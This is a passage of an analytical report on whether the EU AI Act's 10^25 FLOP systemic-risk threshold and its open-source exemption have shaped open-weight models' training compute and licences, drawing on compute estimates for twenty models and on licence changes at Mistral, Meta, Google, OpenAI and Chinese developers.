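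A French bakery chain can stay at 49 employees for years and lose little, but a developer that stays at 10^25 FLOP while its competitors use more falls further behind with each generation, so V(c) − V(10^25) grows until crossing the line is worthwhile. There are also far fewer models than firms. Garicano and colleagues had around 200,000 manufacturing firms and a well-established size distribution to compare them with. With a few dozen models near the line, chance alone could produce a cluster or a gap.

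### What counts as training compute

As a starting point, the European Commission counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities toward the 10^25 FLOP line, including later fine-tuning. A provider's own updates are part of the same model, so their compute adds to the same total. A developer that wants to stay below the line therefore has to leave room for future versions, and might finish its main training run well short of it.

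Developers must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training data produced by another model, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 non-public samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. Developers can also leave out the compute used for safety testing, failed experiments, exploratory research and training auxiliary models that score the main model's answers.

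The most important omission is that when a developer distils a large model, training a smaller one to imitate it, the smaller model's total doesn't include the compute used to train the large one. A company could train a large model, keep it closed, and distil it into an open model that stays below 10^25 FLOP and keeps the exemption. The company would have systemic-risk duties for the large model once it was on the market, but those duties would not extend to the small one.

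Distillation raises V(10^25), which shrinks V(c) − V(10^25). Developers then give up less by staying below the line, and more of them may choose to do so. The models they release are more capable than you would expect from their recorded compute. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists distillation, reinforcement learning and more efficient training among the reasons compute has become a less reliable guide to capability.

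The compute count is also imprecise. Providers must give an estimate that they believe is accurate to within 30%. They aren't entitled to choose the lowest convenient number, and the European Commission expects them to record their assumptions. Still, a developer that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the line. This error makes the step at the line less sharp and any bunching below it harder to detect. Garicano and colleagues show that enough error in measuring firm size makes the effect of the French rules almost impossible to see.

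### Building on someone else's model

The Commission's one-third rule of thumb for modified models also lets a company work with a model above the line without taking on systemic-risk duties. If an open-weight model was trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, another company could modify it with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and avoid those duties, because that is just under a third of the original compute, even though it exceeds the threshold for an entire model. The original provider has already paid K for the model as first released.

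If a company modifies a model with systemic risk using more than a third of the compute used to train the original, the full systemic-risk duties apply to it, including notification. If it doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, it should use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other model. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach these levels and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

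A company that becomes the provider of a modified model has to count the compute used to train the original weights as well as its own. If it takes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 3 × 10^24, it has added more than a third of the original compute, so under the rule of thumb it becomes a provider, and the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the line. If it adds only 2.5 × 10^24, the total is still above the line, but under the rule of thumb the company is not a provider. This removes much of the reason to stay below the line for companies content to adapt existing models, which open weights allow them to do.

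### Designation, rebuttal and a higher line

The Commission can designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider then has to wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and needs new reasons. A provider whose model is above the line may succeed in rebutting the presumption that it poses systemic risk.

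Both possibilities make the step smaller. Let q be the chance that the Commission designates a model that stayed at the line, and r the chance that it accepts a rebuttal for one that crossed. An open developer then stops only if

V(c) − V(10^25) < (1 − q − r)(K + E).

For a closed developer, K replaces K + E. If q is 10% and r is 20%, the step is 30% lower. The formula slightly exaggerates the effect of a rebuttal, because the duties apply while the Commission is deciding. The Commission can also still designate the model after a successful rebuttal.

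In practice q seems to be low. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reports for the news service MLex that in February 2026 the Commission put off work on the criteria for designating models. The Commission can still designate models without further criteria, because the Act already lists some in an annex. But a developer just below the line had little reason that spring to expect it to do so.

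The Commission can raise the compute line through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. In July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher line to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and the Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September.

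LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

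A developer planning a long training run has to guess where the line will be when it releases the model. If it expects the line to rise, it has less reason to stop at 10^25, because it may bear the continuing part of K only briefly, though it would still have to pay for the initial evaluations. A higher line would also restore the exemption for open models between the old line and the new one. Developers with larger budgets could then bunch at the new line.

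### Enforcement to date

The cost of crossing the line also depends on the penalty for not complying. If the start-up in the table has more than about a 4% chance of receiving the maximum fine of €15 million, complying for €620,000 is cheaper than taking that risk. This comparison leaves out harm to its reputation and the possibility that the Commission orders a recall.

In its guidelines, the Commission promises a collaborative and staged approach to enforcement, with particular consideration for companies that had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025, which are the developers most likely to be deciding whether to cross for the first time. Companies that sign the Code of Practice can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow it. Companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and model access, so K is probably higher for them.

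The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published as its enforcement powers took effect, announces a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models. It doesn't name any model the Commission has designated or any provider it has fined. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. An undated guide by the law firm Metaverse Law says no list had appeared at the time of writing.

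The first known requests concern incidents at large companies. In November 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety failures, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other organisations urge the EU to follow up such requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The signatories want the EU to be able to check what providers declare, including their use of compute. Until it can, a developer slightly above the line takes a fairly small risk by reporting a figure slightly below it.

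## Whether open-weight models cluster below the line

If the rules deter developers from crossing 10^25 FLOP, many open-weight models should fall just below that line and few just above it. No such pattern is visible so far. Most open-weight models with well-documented training used less than half that much compute, and the two that clearly exceeded the line were both released in mid-2024. Several larger models from 2026 are close to the line, but estimates of their compute are too rough to show which side they are on.

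### Two ways to estimate training compute

Few developers publish a FLOP total, so outsiders usually have to calculate one. If they know the size of the model and the amount of training data, they can use a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. During training, each active parameter takes part in about two arithmetic steps per token to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. In a dense model, all parameters are active for every token. A sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, has many specialised parts and sends each token through only a few of them, so its active parameters may be a twentieth of the total.

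Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a dense model. For its 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's published total. The formula covers only the main training run, but fine-tuning also counts towards the line, as does reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards good answers.

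The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. It is the weakest input, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Meta reported about 31 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 2.8 million hours on the similar H800 for DeepSeek V3. Dividing the totals from the first method by what those chips could have done at full speed gives a utilisation of about a third for both models. Both projects were unusually well run, so 20% to 40% seems a fair range for other large developers.

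### Mistral Large 4

The European open-weight model closest to the line is Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI. Mistral opened a preview on 6 October 2026 and has since published the weights, which Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* said were planned for 27 October. The model is sparse, with about one trillion parameters. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* gives 52 billion active parameters for the published version, while the preview announcement gave 49 billion.

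The model crosses the line at 32 trillion training tokens if it has 52 billion active parameters, and at 34 trillion if it has 49 billion. Mistral's announcement, as relayed in The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*, does not include a token count, but it lists the hardware as 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs. Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 4,000 and adds that training took two months.

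Nvidia rates each of these GPUs at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Over 60 days, 3,800 of them could perform 4.9 × 10^25 operations at full speed. That gives

- 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% utilisation;
- 1.6 × 10^25 at one third;
- 2.0 × 10^25 at 40%.

Journal du Net puts the cluster's power at about 10 megawatts, which is enough for 4,000 GPUs but not for 8,000. Nvidia's racks of 72 GPUs draw roughly 120 kilowatts, so 4,000 GPUs need almost 7 megawatts before cooling and other equipment, and 8,000 would need more than 13. The figures above would double if "chip" meant Nvidia's module that combines two Blackwell GPUs with one Grace processor, as it sometimes does.

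The two methods agree poorly. Using 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would mean training on about 53 trillion tokens, more than the developers of comparable models have reported. Utilisation may have been lower than a third, or part of the two months may have gone into reinforcement learning, which tends to use chips less efficiently. But the total could exceed 2 × 10^25 FLOP if Mistral used 8-bit numbers, which these GPUs process twice as fast.

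After the preview, Mistral continued reinforcement learning for three weeks. If this used the whole cluster at the same utilisation, it added about a third to the total compute. Journal du Net also reports plans for a major update within two months, which would count towards the same model under the Commission's guidelines. Mistral Large 4 has therefore probably passed the line of 10^25 FLOP or soon will, although these figures cannot prove it. This schedule suggests that Mistral is not determined to keep its main model below the line.

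Its predecessor, Mistral Large 3, is harder to place. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) reports that the company trained the model on 3,000 Nvidia H200 GPUs and that 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters are active, but does not give the training time. At one-third utilisation, those chips would need almost four months to perform 10^25 operations, and the model would have to process 41 trillion tokens in that time. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* page lists every detail of the training data as undisclosed. Large 3 probably stayed below the line, but perhaps not by much.

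### Twenty models from 2024 to 2026

The table gives compute in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the line is at 10. "Disclosed" means the developer published the total. "Calculated" means the estimate uses parameter and token counts from the developer's technical report or model card. These estimates are probably within about 30% of the true figure for the main training run, but they leave out later training.

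"Assumed" means the token count is a guess. For Mistral Large 2 the range is 9 to 18 trillion, which covers the counts for the other large 2024 models in the table. For later models it is 15 to 40 trillion, which covers nearly all the counts published in 2025 and 2026. The parameter counts of the 2026 Chinese models come from Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*.

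| Model | Released | Active parameters (billion) | Tokens (trillion) | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Europe** | | | | | |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 | 9–18 | 6.6–13 | Assumed |
| EuroLLM-9B | December 2024 | 9 | 4 | 0.2 | Calculated |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | September 2025 | 70 | 15 | 6.3 | Calculated |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 41 | 15–40 | 3.7–9.8 | Assumed |
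| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 52 | 15–40 | 5–20 | Assumed tokens and hardware |
| **United States** | | | | | |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | June 2024 | 340 | 9 | 18 | Calculated |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 | 15.6 | 38 | Disclosed |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | March 2025 | 27 | 14 | 2.3 | Calculated |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | 17 | 40 | 4.1 | Calculated |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 17 | 22 | 2.2 | Calculated |
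| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 5 | – | 1.5–3.0 | Published chip-hours, 20–40% utilisation |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | March 2026 | 12 | 25 | 1.8 | Calculated |
| **China** | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 73 | 18 | 7.9 | Calculated |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 | Calculated |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 22 | 36 | 4.8 | Calculated |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 | Calculated |
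| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 104 | 15–40 | 9.4–25 | Assumed |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 49 | 15–40 | 4.4–12 | Assumed |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 2026 | 40 | 15–40 | 3.6–9.6 | Assumed |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 2026 | 42 | 15–40 | 3.8–10 | Assumed |

This selection of well-known models leaves out some recent American ones. Reflection AI, a start-up backed by Nvidia, presented its first open model in the same week as Mistral's preview. According to Digi24's *Franța intră în cursa cu giganții AI din China*, the company claims performance comparable to GLM 5.2, an earlier Chinese model. Comparable performance is weak evidence of how much compute a model used, because developers differ widely in how efficiently they train.

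### Is there bunching?

Thirteen of the twenty models have reasonably firm compute figures. Two are above the line and eleven are below it, most of them well below. Eight used between 1.5 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and their developers could have used two to seven times as much without crossing. The consequences of crossing cannot explain why they stopped so early. Of the thirteen, only Apertus and Qwen2.5-72B are below the line but within a factor of two of it.

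Meta's next open models after Llama 3.1 405B do not look like a response to the line. They used about a tenth as much compute or less, whereas a developer responding to the line would drop to just below it. The timing alone is consistent with an effect, since Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4 340B came out shortly before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and no later model in the table is certain to have crossed the line.

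Meta was also still training larger models. In April 2025 it previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters. If Behemoth was trained on all 30 trillion tokens that Meta reported for the overall Llama 4 data, its training took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta has not published Behemoth's weights, but it used the model to help train Maverick through distillation, so Maverick's 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP understates the compute behind it. This resembles the route under the line that the Commission's counting rules leave open, although Meta could have chosen it simply because a small model is cheaper to run.

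The strongest candidates for bunching are Mistral Large 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, all 2026 models with 40 to 52 billion active parameters. They would reach the line at between 32 and 42 trillion training tokens, towards the upper end of what developers have reported. If all four used about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, that would be suspicious, but their training compute could equally range from 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K3 would cross the line with 16 trillion tokens, barely more than Moonshot used for its much smaller predecessor, so it is probably above the line.

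Chinese models are a useful comparison because their developers have large markets outside Europe and may worry less about EU enforcement. Their training compute has followed much the same pattern as that of American and European models, mostly falling between 3 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP until 2025 and then close to the line or above it. This suggests that the AI Act is not the main cause of the pattern. The comparison is imperfect because a Chinese company that uploads weights for Europeans to download has the same legal duties as Mistral.

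Licences offer a small hint about the exemption's effect. Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2 and Mistral Large 4 are above the line or near it, and all three have restricted licences, so they had no exemption to lose by crossing it. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Mistral AI* records a research licence for Large 2, and according to Lautier, companies need Mistral's agreement to resell access to Large 4. This pattern fits the idea that the exemption keeps openly licensed models smaller, but companies also have commercial reasons to restrict their most expensive models.

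It is too early to say much about the period since the duties began. Developers pay for a model's research and training well before they release it, so Epoch AI, a research organisation with a large database of AI models, matches a company's spending to the models it releases a quarter later. With that lag, models released before November 2025 mostly reflect decisions made before the duties applied in August. Only seven of the twenty models came out later, and six of those have assumed token counts.

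### Other reasons to stop below 10^25

Developers of open-weight models often have far less computing power than their closed competitors. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in one year than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A training run at the line costs only tens of millions of euros, which most of these companies could raise. But they also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, and a run that occupies all their chips for months delays that work.

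Mistral's history fits well with the explanation that a lack of chips kept open-weight models below the line. The cluster used for Large 4 had about three times the peak speed of the one used for Large 3, and estimated training compute rose with it. At one-third utilisation, the newer cluster passes 10^25 FLOP in about five weeks. A lack of chips could therefore have kept Large 3 below the line, but it would not limit a model trained on today's cluster in the same way.

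New funding does not immediately give a developer more computing power. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Journal du Net in October 2026 that chips bought with the company's previous funding round would arrive only in the coming weeks. He also said that most Chinese laboratories use two to three times as many GPUs as Mistral, and that the largest competitors have between several hundred thousand and a million.

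American restrictions on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies probably also keep some models smaller, but the restrictions can be evaded. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, enough for many clusters of the size Mistral used. A chip shortage cannot explain why Google, OpenAI and Nvidia released such small open-weight models.

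Sparse architectures are the clearest reason for the drop after 2024. A dense model with 405 billion parameters reaches the line after about 4 trillion tokens. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters but only 37 billion active, would need 45 trillion. Epoch AI describes DeepSeek V3 as the best openly available base model of its time, although it used a tenth of Llama 3's compute, and estimates that training efficiency generally improves about threefold a year. Nearly every large open-weight model in the table since then is sparse, including those from Mistral, whose 2024 models were dense.

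The Act's systemic-risk threshold is based on training compute, not model size, so a sparse model can be larger than a dense one and still stay below the line. This could have encouraged some developers to adopt sparse designs sooner. But sparse models are also cheaper to run, and for a popular model that saves much more than avoiding the systemic-risk duties would.

People who download weights have to run them on their own machines, which creates demand for smaller models. Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-120b each fit on a single data-centre GPU, and Mistral AI advertised a compressed version of Large 3 that runs on one server with eight older GPUs. Companies that rent access often prefer cheap models too. In July 2026, five Chinese open-weight models had the highest weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*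 (2026). Businesses used such models for routine coding, summaries and customer service, and kept expensive ones for harder problems.

This explanation works best for the American companies, which had enough chips to use much more compute. It explains a small number of active parameters better than it explains low compute, because a developer can always train a small model on more data. But a model with 5 billion active parameters would need more than 300 trillion tokens to reach the line, and most developers would get more from a larger model long before that.

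These explanations together account for the broad pattern without invoking the AI Act. They do not rule out that the Act had a small effect on developers who would otherwise have gone slightly over the line.

### How many models a test would need

Suppose researchers count the models within a factor of two of the line, from 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and that without the Act half would fall on each side. If a share f of the developers who would have been just above the line move below it, the proportion below rises from 1/2 to (1 + f)/2. The table shows how many models researchers would need in that range to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

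| Share of developers who move below (f) | Models needed if compute is known exactly | Models needed if estimates are typically off by a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 30 | about 230 |
| 25% | about 125 | about 920 |
| 10% | about 780 | about 5,800 |

The numbers in the last column are much higher because errors of that size put about a third of the models in the range on the wrong side of the line. Only three of the twenty models above have firm figures within the range, and seven more might belong there. Detecting even a very strong effect, with half of the affected developers moving, would require about three times as many models, all with exact figures.

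Isolating the exemption's effect is far harder, because researchers would have to compare openly licensed models with restricted ones. In the earlier illustration, the exemption widened by about 8% the range of developers who drop back to the line. So if half of the developers with restricted licences dropped back, 54% of those with open licences would. Detecting that difference would take about 7,000 models in each group. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* listed 221 models known or likely to have exceeded even 10^23 FLOP by 2024, and 23 of those were not language models.

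The number of models near the line should increase. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counted over 30 open and closed models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI expects regulators either to deal with many models above such thresholds or to raise the thresholds over time. If the Commission raises the line, researchers could check whether any cluster of models just below it moves too. That would be much better evidence that the rule affects training decisions than a cluster at 10^25 alone, since budgets and chip supply would not change on the same day.

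A larger sample would still have missing data. Of those 221 large models, 94 had no confirmed compute figure. Epoch AI says its coverage depends on what companies and researchers make public. It also searched more thoroughly for models above 10^25 FLOP than for models just below. It reviewed all recent releases from seven companies with enough hardware, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. For lesser-known developers, it looked for models that scored at least as well on benchmarks as weaker models known to be above the line. That search could miss models just below the line with modest scores, which would hide part of any bunching.

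Developers' silence can also make published compute figures cluster below the line even if the actual figures do not. A developer that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model can safely publish the figure, but one that used 1.1 × 10^25 has a reason to keep it private.

The exemption makes this harder to correct because it waives the technical documentation that lists the computing resources used for training. Regulators can therefore ask the developer of a closed model for a compute figure that the developer of an exempt model may never have had to write down in that form.

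## Whether licences have become more permissive

A developer who already publishes weights can qualify for the exemption by changing the licence, without extra chips or engineering. Several large developers adopted permissive licences in 2025. But the main Chinese developers did so before the EU had explained which licences would qualify, and Mistral has since put restrictions back on its strongest models. Competition for users and the wish to earn money from hosting explain this sequence better than EU law does.

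Developers have known the principle of the exemption since legislators settled the Act's text in early 2024. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the final guidelines, notes that they expanded the conditions and gave more examples of qualifying and disqualifying licences. Before the guidelines came out in July 2025, developers therefore had little guidance on whether a particular clause would disqualify a model from the exemption.

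### Mistral's changes of direction

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence in September 2023, and did the same with the larger Mixtral models over the following months. In 2024, as the AI Act was becoming law, it released several new models under restrictive licences, including Mistral Large 2 in July.

Mistral AI's research licence for Large 2 allows only personal, scientific or academic research with no direct or indirect connection to business. Employees may not use the model in their daily work, and companies may not test it for a product meant to make money. Companies also can't pass on copies or offer hosted access, whether or not they charge for it. The same limits apply to modified versions and to the text the model produces. In *Mistral Large 2*, the software developer Simon Willison considered the model less open than Llama 3.1, which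 Meta had released a day earlier.

On 30 January 2025, Mistral released Mistral Small 3 under Apache 2.0 and announced that it would use that licence for its general-purpose models and gradually move away from its research licence. The announcement came ten days after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model under the MIT licence, and almost six months before the Commission published its guidelines. Mistral also released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025 and Mistral Small 4 under the same licence in March 2026.

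Mistral's return to Apache 2.0 did not cover every model. In December 2025, the same month as Large 3, it released Devstral 2, a large coding model, under what it calls a modified MIT licence. It used a licence of that name again for Medium 3.5, a 128-billion-parameter model released in April 2026. The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning, and code into one* describes the Medium 3.5 licence as a break with Apache 2.0, but Devstral 2 shows that Mistral was already choosing between the two licences model by model.

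Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covers Devstral 2, gives the usual broad permission to use, change and sell the model, but withholds every right from anyone whose company or employer had worldwide revenue above $20 million in the previous month. Read literally, this limit bars an engineer at a large bank from running the model at home. The limit also covers modified versions, so a start-up that adapts the model cannot pass it on to a large customer unless that customer gets a licence from Mistral. LLM Reference's *Mistral Medium 3.5* gives the same limit for that model.

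For Large 4, Mistral wrote another variant, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License. News.at dates the release of the weights to 29 October 2026 and reports that users may train the model further and use it commercially, but need a commercial licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service. According to menow.fr, a company needs no further permission to build the model into its own tools, but does need it to sell access to the model.

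The Large 4 licence is more permissive than the Medium 3.5 licence for some users and less permissive for others. A car manufacturer can run Large 4 on its own servers without asking Mistral, which it could not do with Medium 3.5. A small cloud company could sell access to Medium 3.5 as long as its revenue stayed below the limit, but it needs a separate agreement to sell access to Large 4.

### Which Mistral models could qualify

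| Model | Weights released | Licence | Meets the licence condition? | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 2 | July 2024 | Research licence | No: research only | Could be on either side of the line |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Probably below |
| Small 4 | March 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Far below |
| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Modified MIT | Almost certainly not: revenue limit | Possibly above |
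| Large 4 | October 2026 | Ecosystem licence | Almost certainly not: limit on hosting | Probably above |

The revenue limit works in the same way as a user threshold, though only the threshold is among the Commission's standard examples of a disqualifying term. The hosting clause in the Large 4 licence is disqualifying for a similar reason, because it bars anyone without a separate agreement from one kind of commercial use.

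Apache 2.0 does not have this problem. It lets people license modified versions under their own closed terms, and Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* confirms that this does not disqualify a licence. Mistral also sells access to Large 3, but that should not count as monetising the model, since anyone can download the weights or use them through other companies.

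The compute column is less certain. Small 4 has only about 6 billion active parameters, so Mistral would have had to train it on nearly 280 trillion tokens to reach the compute threshold. Medium 3.5 is dense and would reach it at 13 trillion tokens, fewer than most large models of the past two years used. But such a run would have occupied the Large 3 cluster for months, and Mistral may have used fewer tokens. news.at found nothing in Mistral's documents about how Large 4 is classified under the Act.

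If these estimates are right, Mistral's licences follow the pattern the exemption would produce. Mistral has used Apache 2.0 for the recent models that could benefit from the exemption and restricted licences for those that are probably too large. Even Devstral 2 fits this pattern, since it is a dense model with 123 billion parameters and has a restricted licence, while the smaller version, with 24 billion, has an Apache licence.

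There are good reasons to doubt that the exemption is the cause. Mistral is a French company, so it gains nothing from the waiver of the requirement to appoint an EU representative. It also does some of the waived paperwork anyway. In its announcement of Large 3, it directs customers to technical documentation on its "AI Governance Hub". The remaining savings are probably well under the €100,000 used in the earlier illustration. Mistral would recover that full amount by selling a single large company a commercial licence to Medium 3.5 for €100,000.

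The commercial explanation also accounts for the wording of the restrictions. Large 3 was available on its first day through Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, OpenRouter, Fireworks and Together AI, among others. Mistral may have agreements with some of them, but under Apache 2.0 none of them needed its permission to sell access. The Large 4 licence requires that permission. The revenue limit on Medium 3.5 applies to the customers most able to pay. A company thinking mainly about the exemption would have had no reason to single out resellers and high-revenue customers.

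The commercial explanation does not settle why Mistral gave Large 3, its most capable model at the time, the more generous licence. Mistral may have released Large 3 mainly to win back attention from Chinese open-weight models. It may also have found over the following months that hosting companies were earning money it wanted for itself. The exemption could have tipped a close decision, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

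### Meta, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia

Meta had the easiest way to qualify for the exemption but did not take it. Since Llama 2 in 2023, its licences have required a separate agreement from any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users when the model was released. Only a handful of companies are that large, but having a user threshold in the licence disqualifies the model from the exemption for everyone.

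Meta kept the clause in the Llama 4 licence in April 2025, although the two models it released, Scout and Maverick, are both well below the compute threshold. In 2024 it had loosened a different term by letting people use Llama's output to improve other models if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. That change made Llama more useful to developers but did not bring the licence closer to qualifying for the exemption. The Llama 4 licence also has a clause aimed at users in the EU, which would be a second obstacle.

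This is fairly good evidence that the exemption had little influence on Meta. However, Llama 4 came out before the duties began, so Meta has until August 2027 to comply for those models and may not have seen compliance as urgent.

Google's change looks more like an effect of the exemption. Its terms for Gemma 3, from March 2025, banned a long list of uses and let Google restrict use by anyone it reasonably believed was breaking them. The Commission accepts restrictions on seriously dangerous uses, but Google's list went further, so Gemma 3 probably would not have qualified. In April 2026, nine months after the Commission's guidelines, Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, which has none of the doubtful terms. The largest version has 31 billion parameters, which keeps it below the systemic-risk threshold unless Google trained it on more than 54 trillion tokens.

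Google presented the move to Apache 2.0 as a response to developer feedback. That is plausible, because lawyers at companies that build products already know Apache 2.0 but have to study a custom licence from scratch. By 2026 those companies could choose among several strong Chinese models that came without custom licence terms.

OpenAI went straight from closed models to a permissive licence. It had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019, and it released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 on 5 August 2025. The release came three days after the EU duties began, probably by coincidence, since OpenAI had announced the plan in March and postponed the release more than once. When the plan was announced, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the licence would not exclude services with more than 700 million monthly users, an obvious reference to the limit in Meta's Llama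 licence. OpenAI was competing with Llama for developers, and its licence met the EU's conditions as a by-product.

Nvidia has kept its own licences but made them less restrictive. The licence it used in late 2025 allowed commercial use and redistribution, but ended a user's rights if they removed the model's safety guardrails without adding similar ones. The licence for Nemotron 3 Super, from March 2026, appears to drop that condition. It is unclear whether the condition would have disqualified a model from the exemption, since the Commission allows proportionate safety restrictions. Nvidia also publishes much of Nemotron's training data, which the exemption does not require. Because Nvidia sells chips, it profits when others train and run more models, whatever the licence terms.

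### Chinese licences

The table shows that developers whose business depends less on Europe changed their licences earlier or more than other developers did, which suggests that EU law was not the main reason for the change.

| Developer | Earlier licence | Later licence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024: own licence with a list of banned uses | R1, January 2025: MIT |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024: separate agreement above 100 million monthly users | Qwen3, April 2025: Apache 2.0 |
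| Z.ai | GLM-4-9B, June 2024: registration for commercial use | GLM-4.5, July 2025: MIT |
| Moonshot | Moonlight, February 2025: MIT | Kimi K2, July 2025: MIT with a display condition |
| Meta | Llama 3.1, July 2024: separate agreement above 700 million monthly users | Llama 4, April 2025: same threshold |
| Google | Gemma 3, March 2025: own terms with banned uses | Gemma 4, April 2026: Apache 2.0 |
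| OpenAI | No open-weight language model since 2019 | gpt-oss, August 2025: Apache 2.0 |

DeepSeek and Alibaba had both dropped their restrictions by April 2025, before the guidelines appeared or any duties applied. GLM-4.5 came out days after the guidelines, but Z.ai had already used the MIT licence for other models that spring. The American developers in the table that loosened their licences did so later. This order suggests that R1's success made restrictive licences a competitive disadvantage, and that Western companies then had to match their Chinese rivals.

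Alibaba's earlier choices also look commercial. In September 2024 it released most sizes of Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0 and restricted only two, with 3 and 72 billion parameters. Both were below the compute threshold and above the rough minimum for a general-purpose model, so the exemption gave Alibaba the same reason to license them openly as it did for the other sizes.

The comparison has the same weakness as the one for training compute, because the Act applies to Chinese developers too. As foreign providers, they gain more from the exemption than Mistral does. They had known the principle of the exemption since 2024 and could have guessed that MIT and Apache licences would qualify. But if the exemption led DeepSeek to choose a permissive licence in January 2025, it would be strange that Meta, which has a far larger European business, did not do the same three months later.

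Chinese licences have not all moved in one direction either. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Mistral's modified MIT licence uses the same revenue figure, but a company above it loses all its rights. The Commission allows licences to require credit, although it might object to a condition that applies only above a certain size. In April 2026, the same month Mistral restricted Medium 3.5, the Chinese developer MiniMax released its M2.7 model under stricter terms than Moonshot's, which require permission for commercial use. Developers in both places seem to have loosened their licences when they needed users and tightened some of them when they wanted revenue.

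A stronger test would be to examine licences for models to which the exemption cannot apply. If developers loosened licences just as often for models above 10^25 FLOP, or for those too small to count as general-purpose, the exemption could not explain the change. There are too few open-weight models above 10^25 FLOP to run that test now. The restrictive licences on Mistral's two largest recent models suggest that the exemption has an effect, but both models come from one company, which has an obvious commercial reason to restrict them.

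### What developers say about their licences

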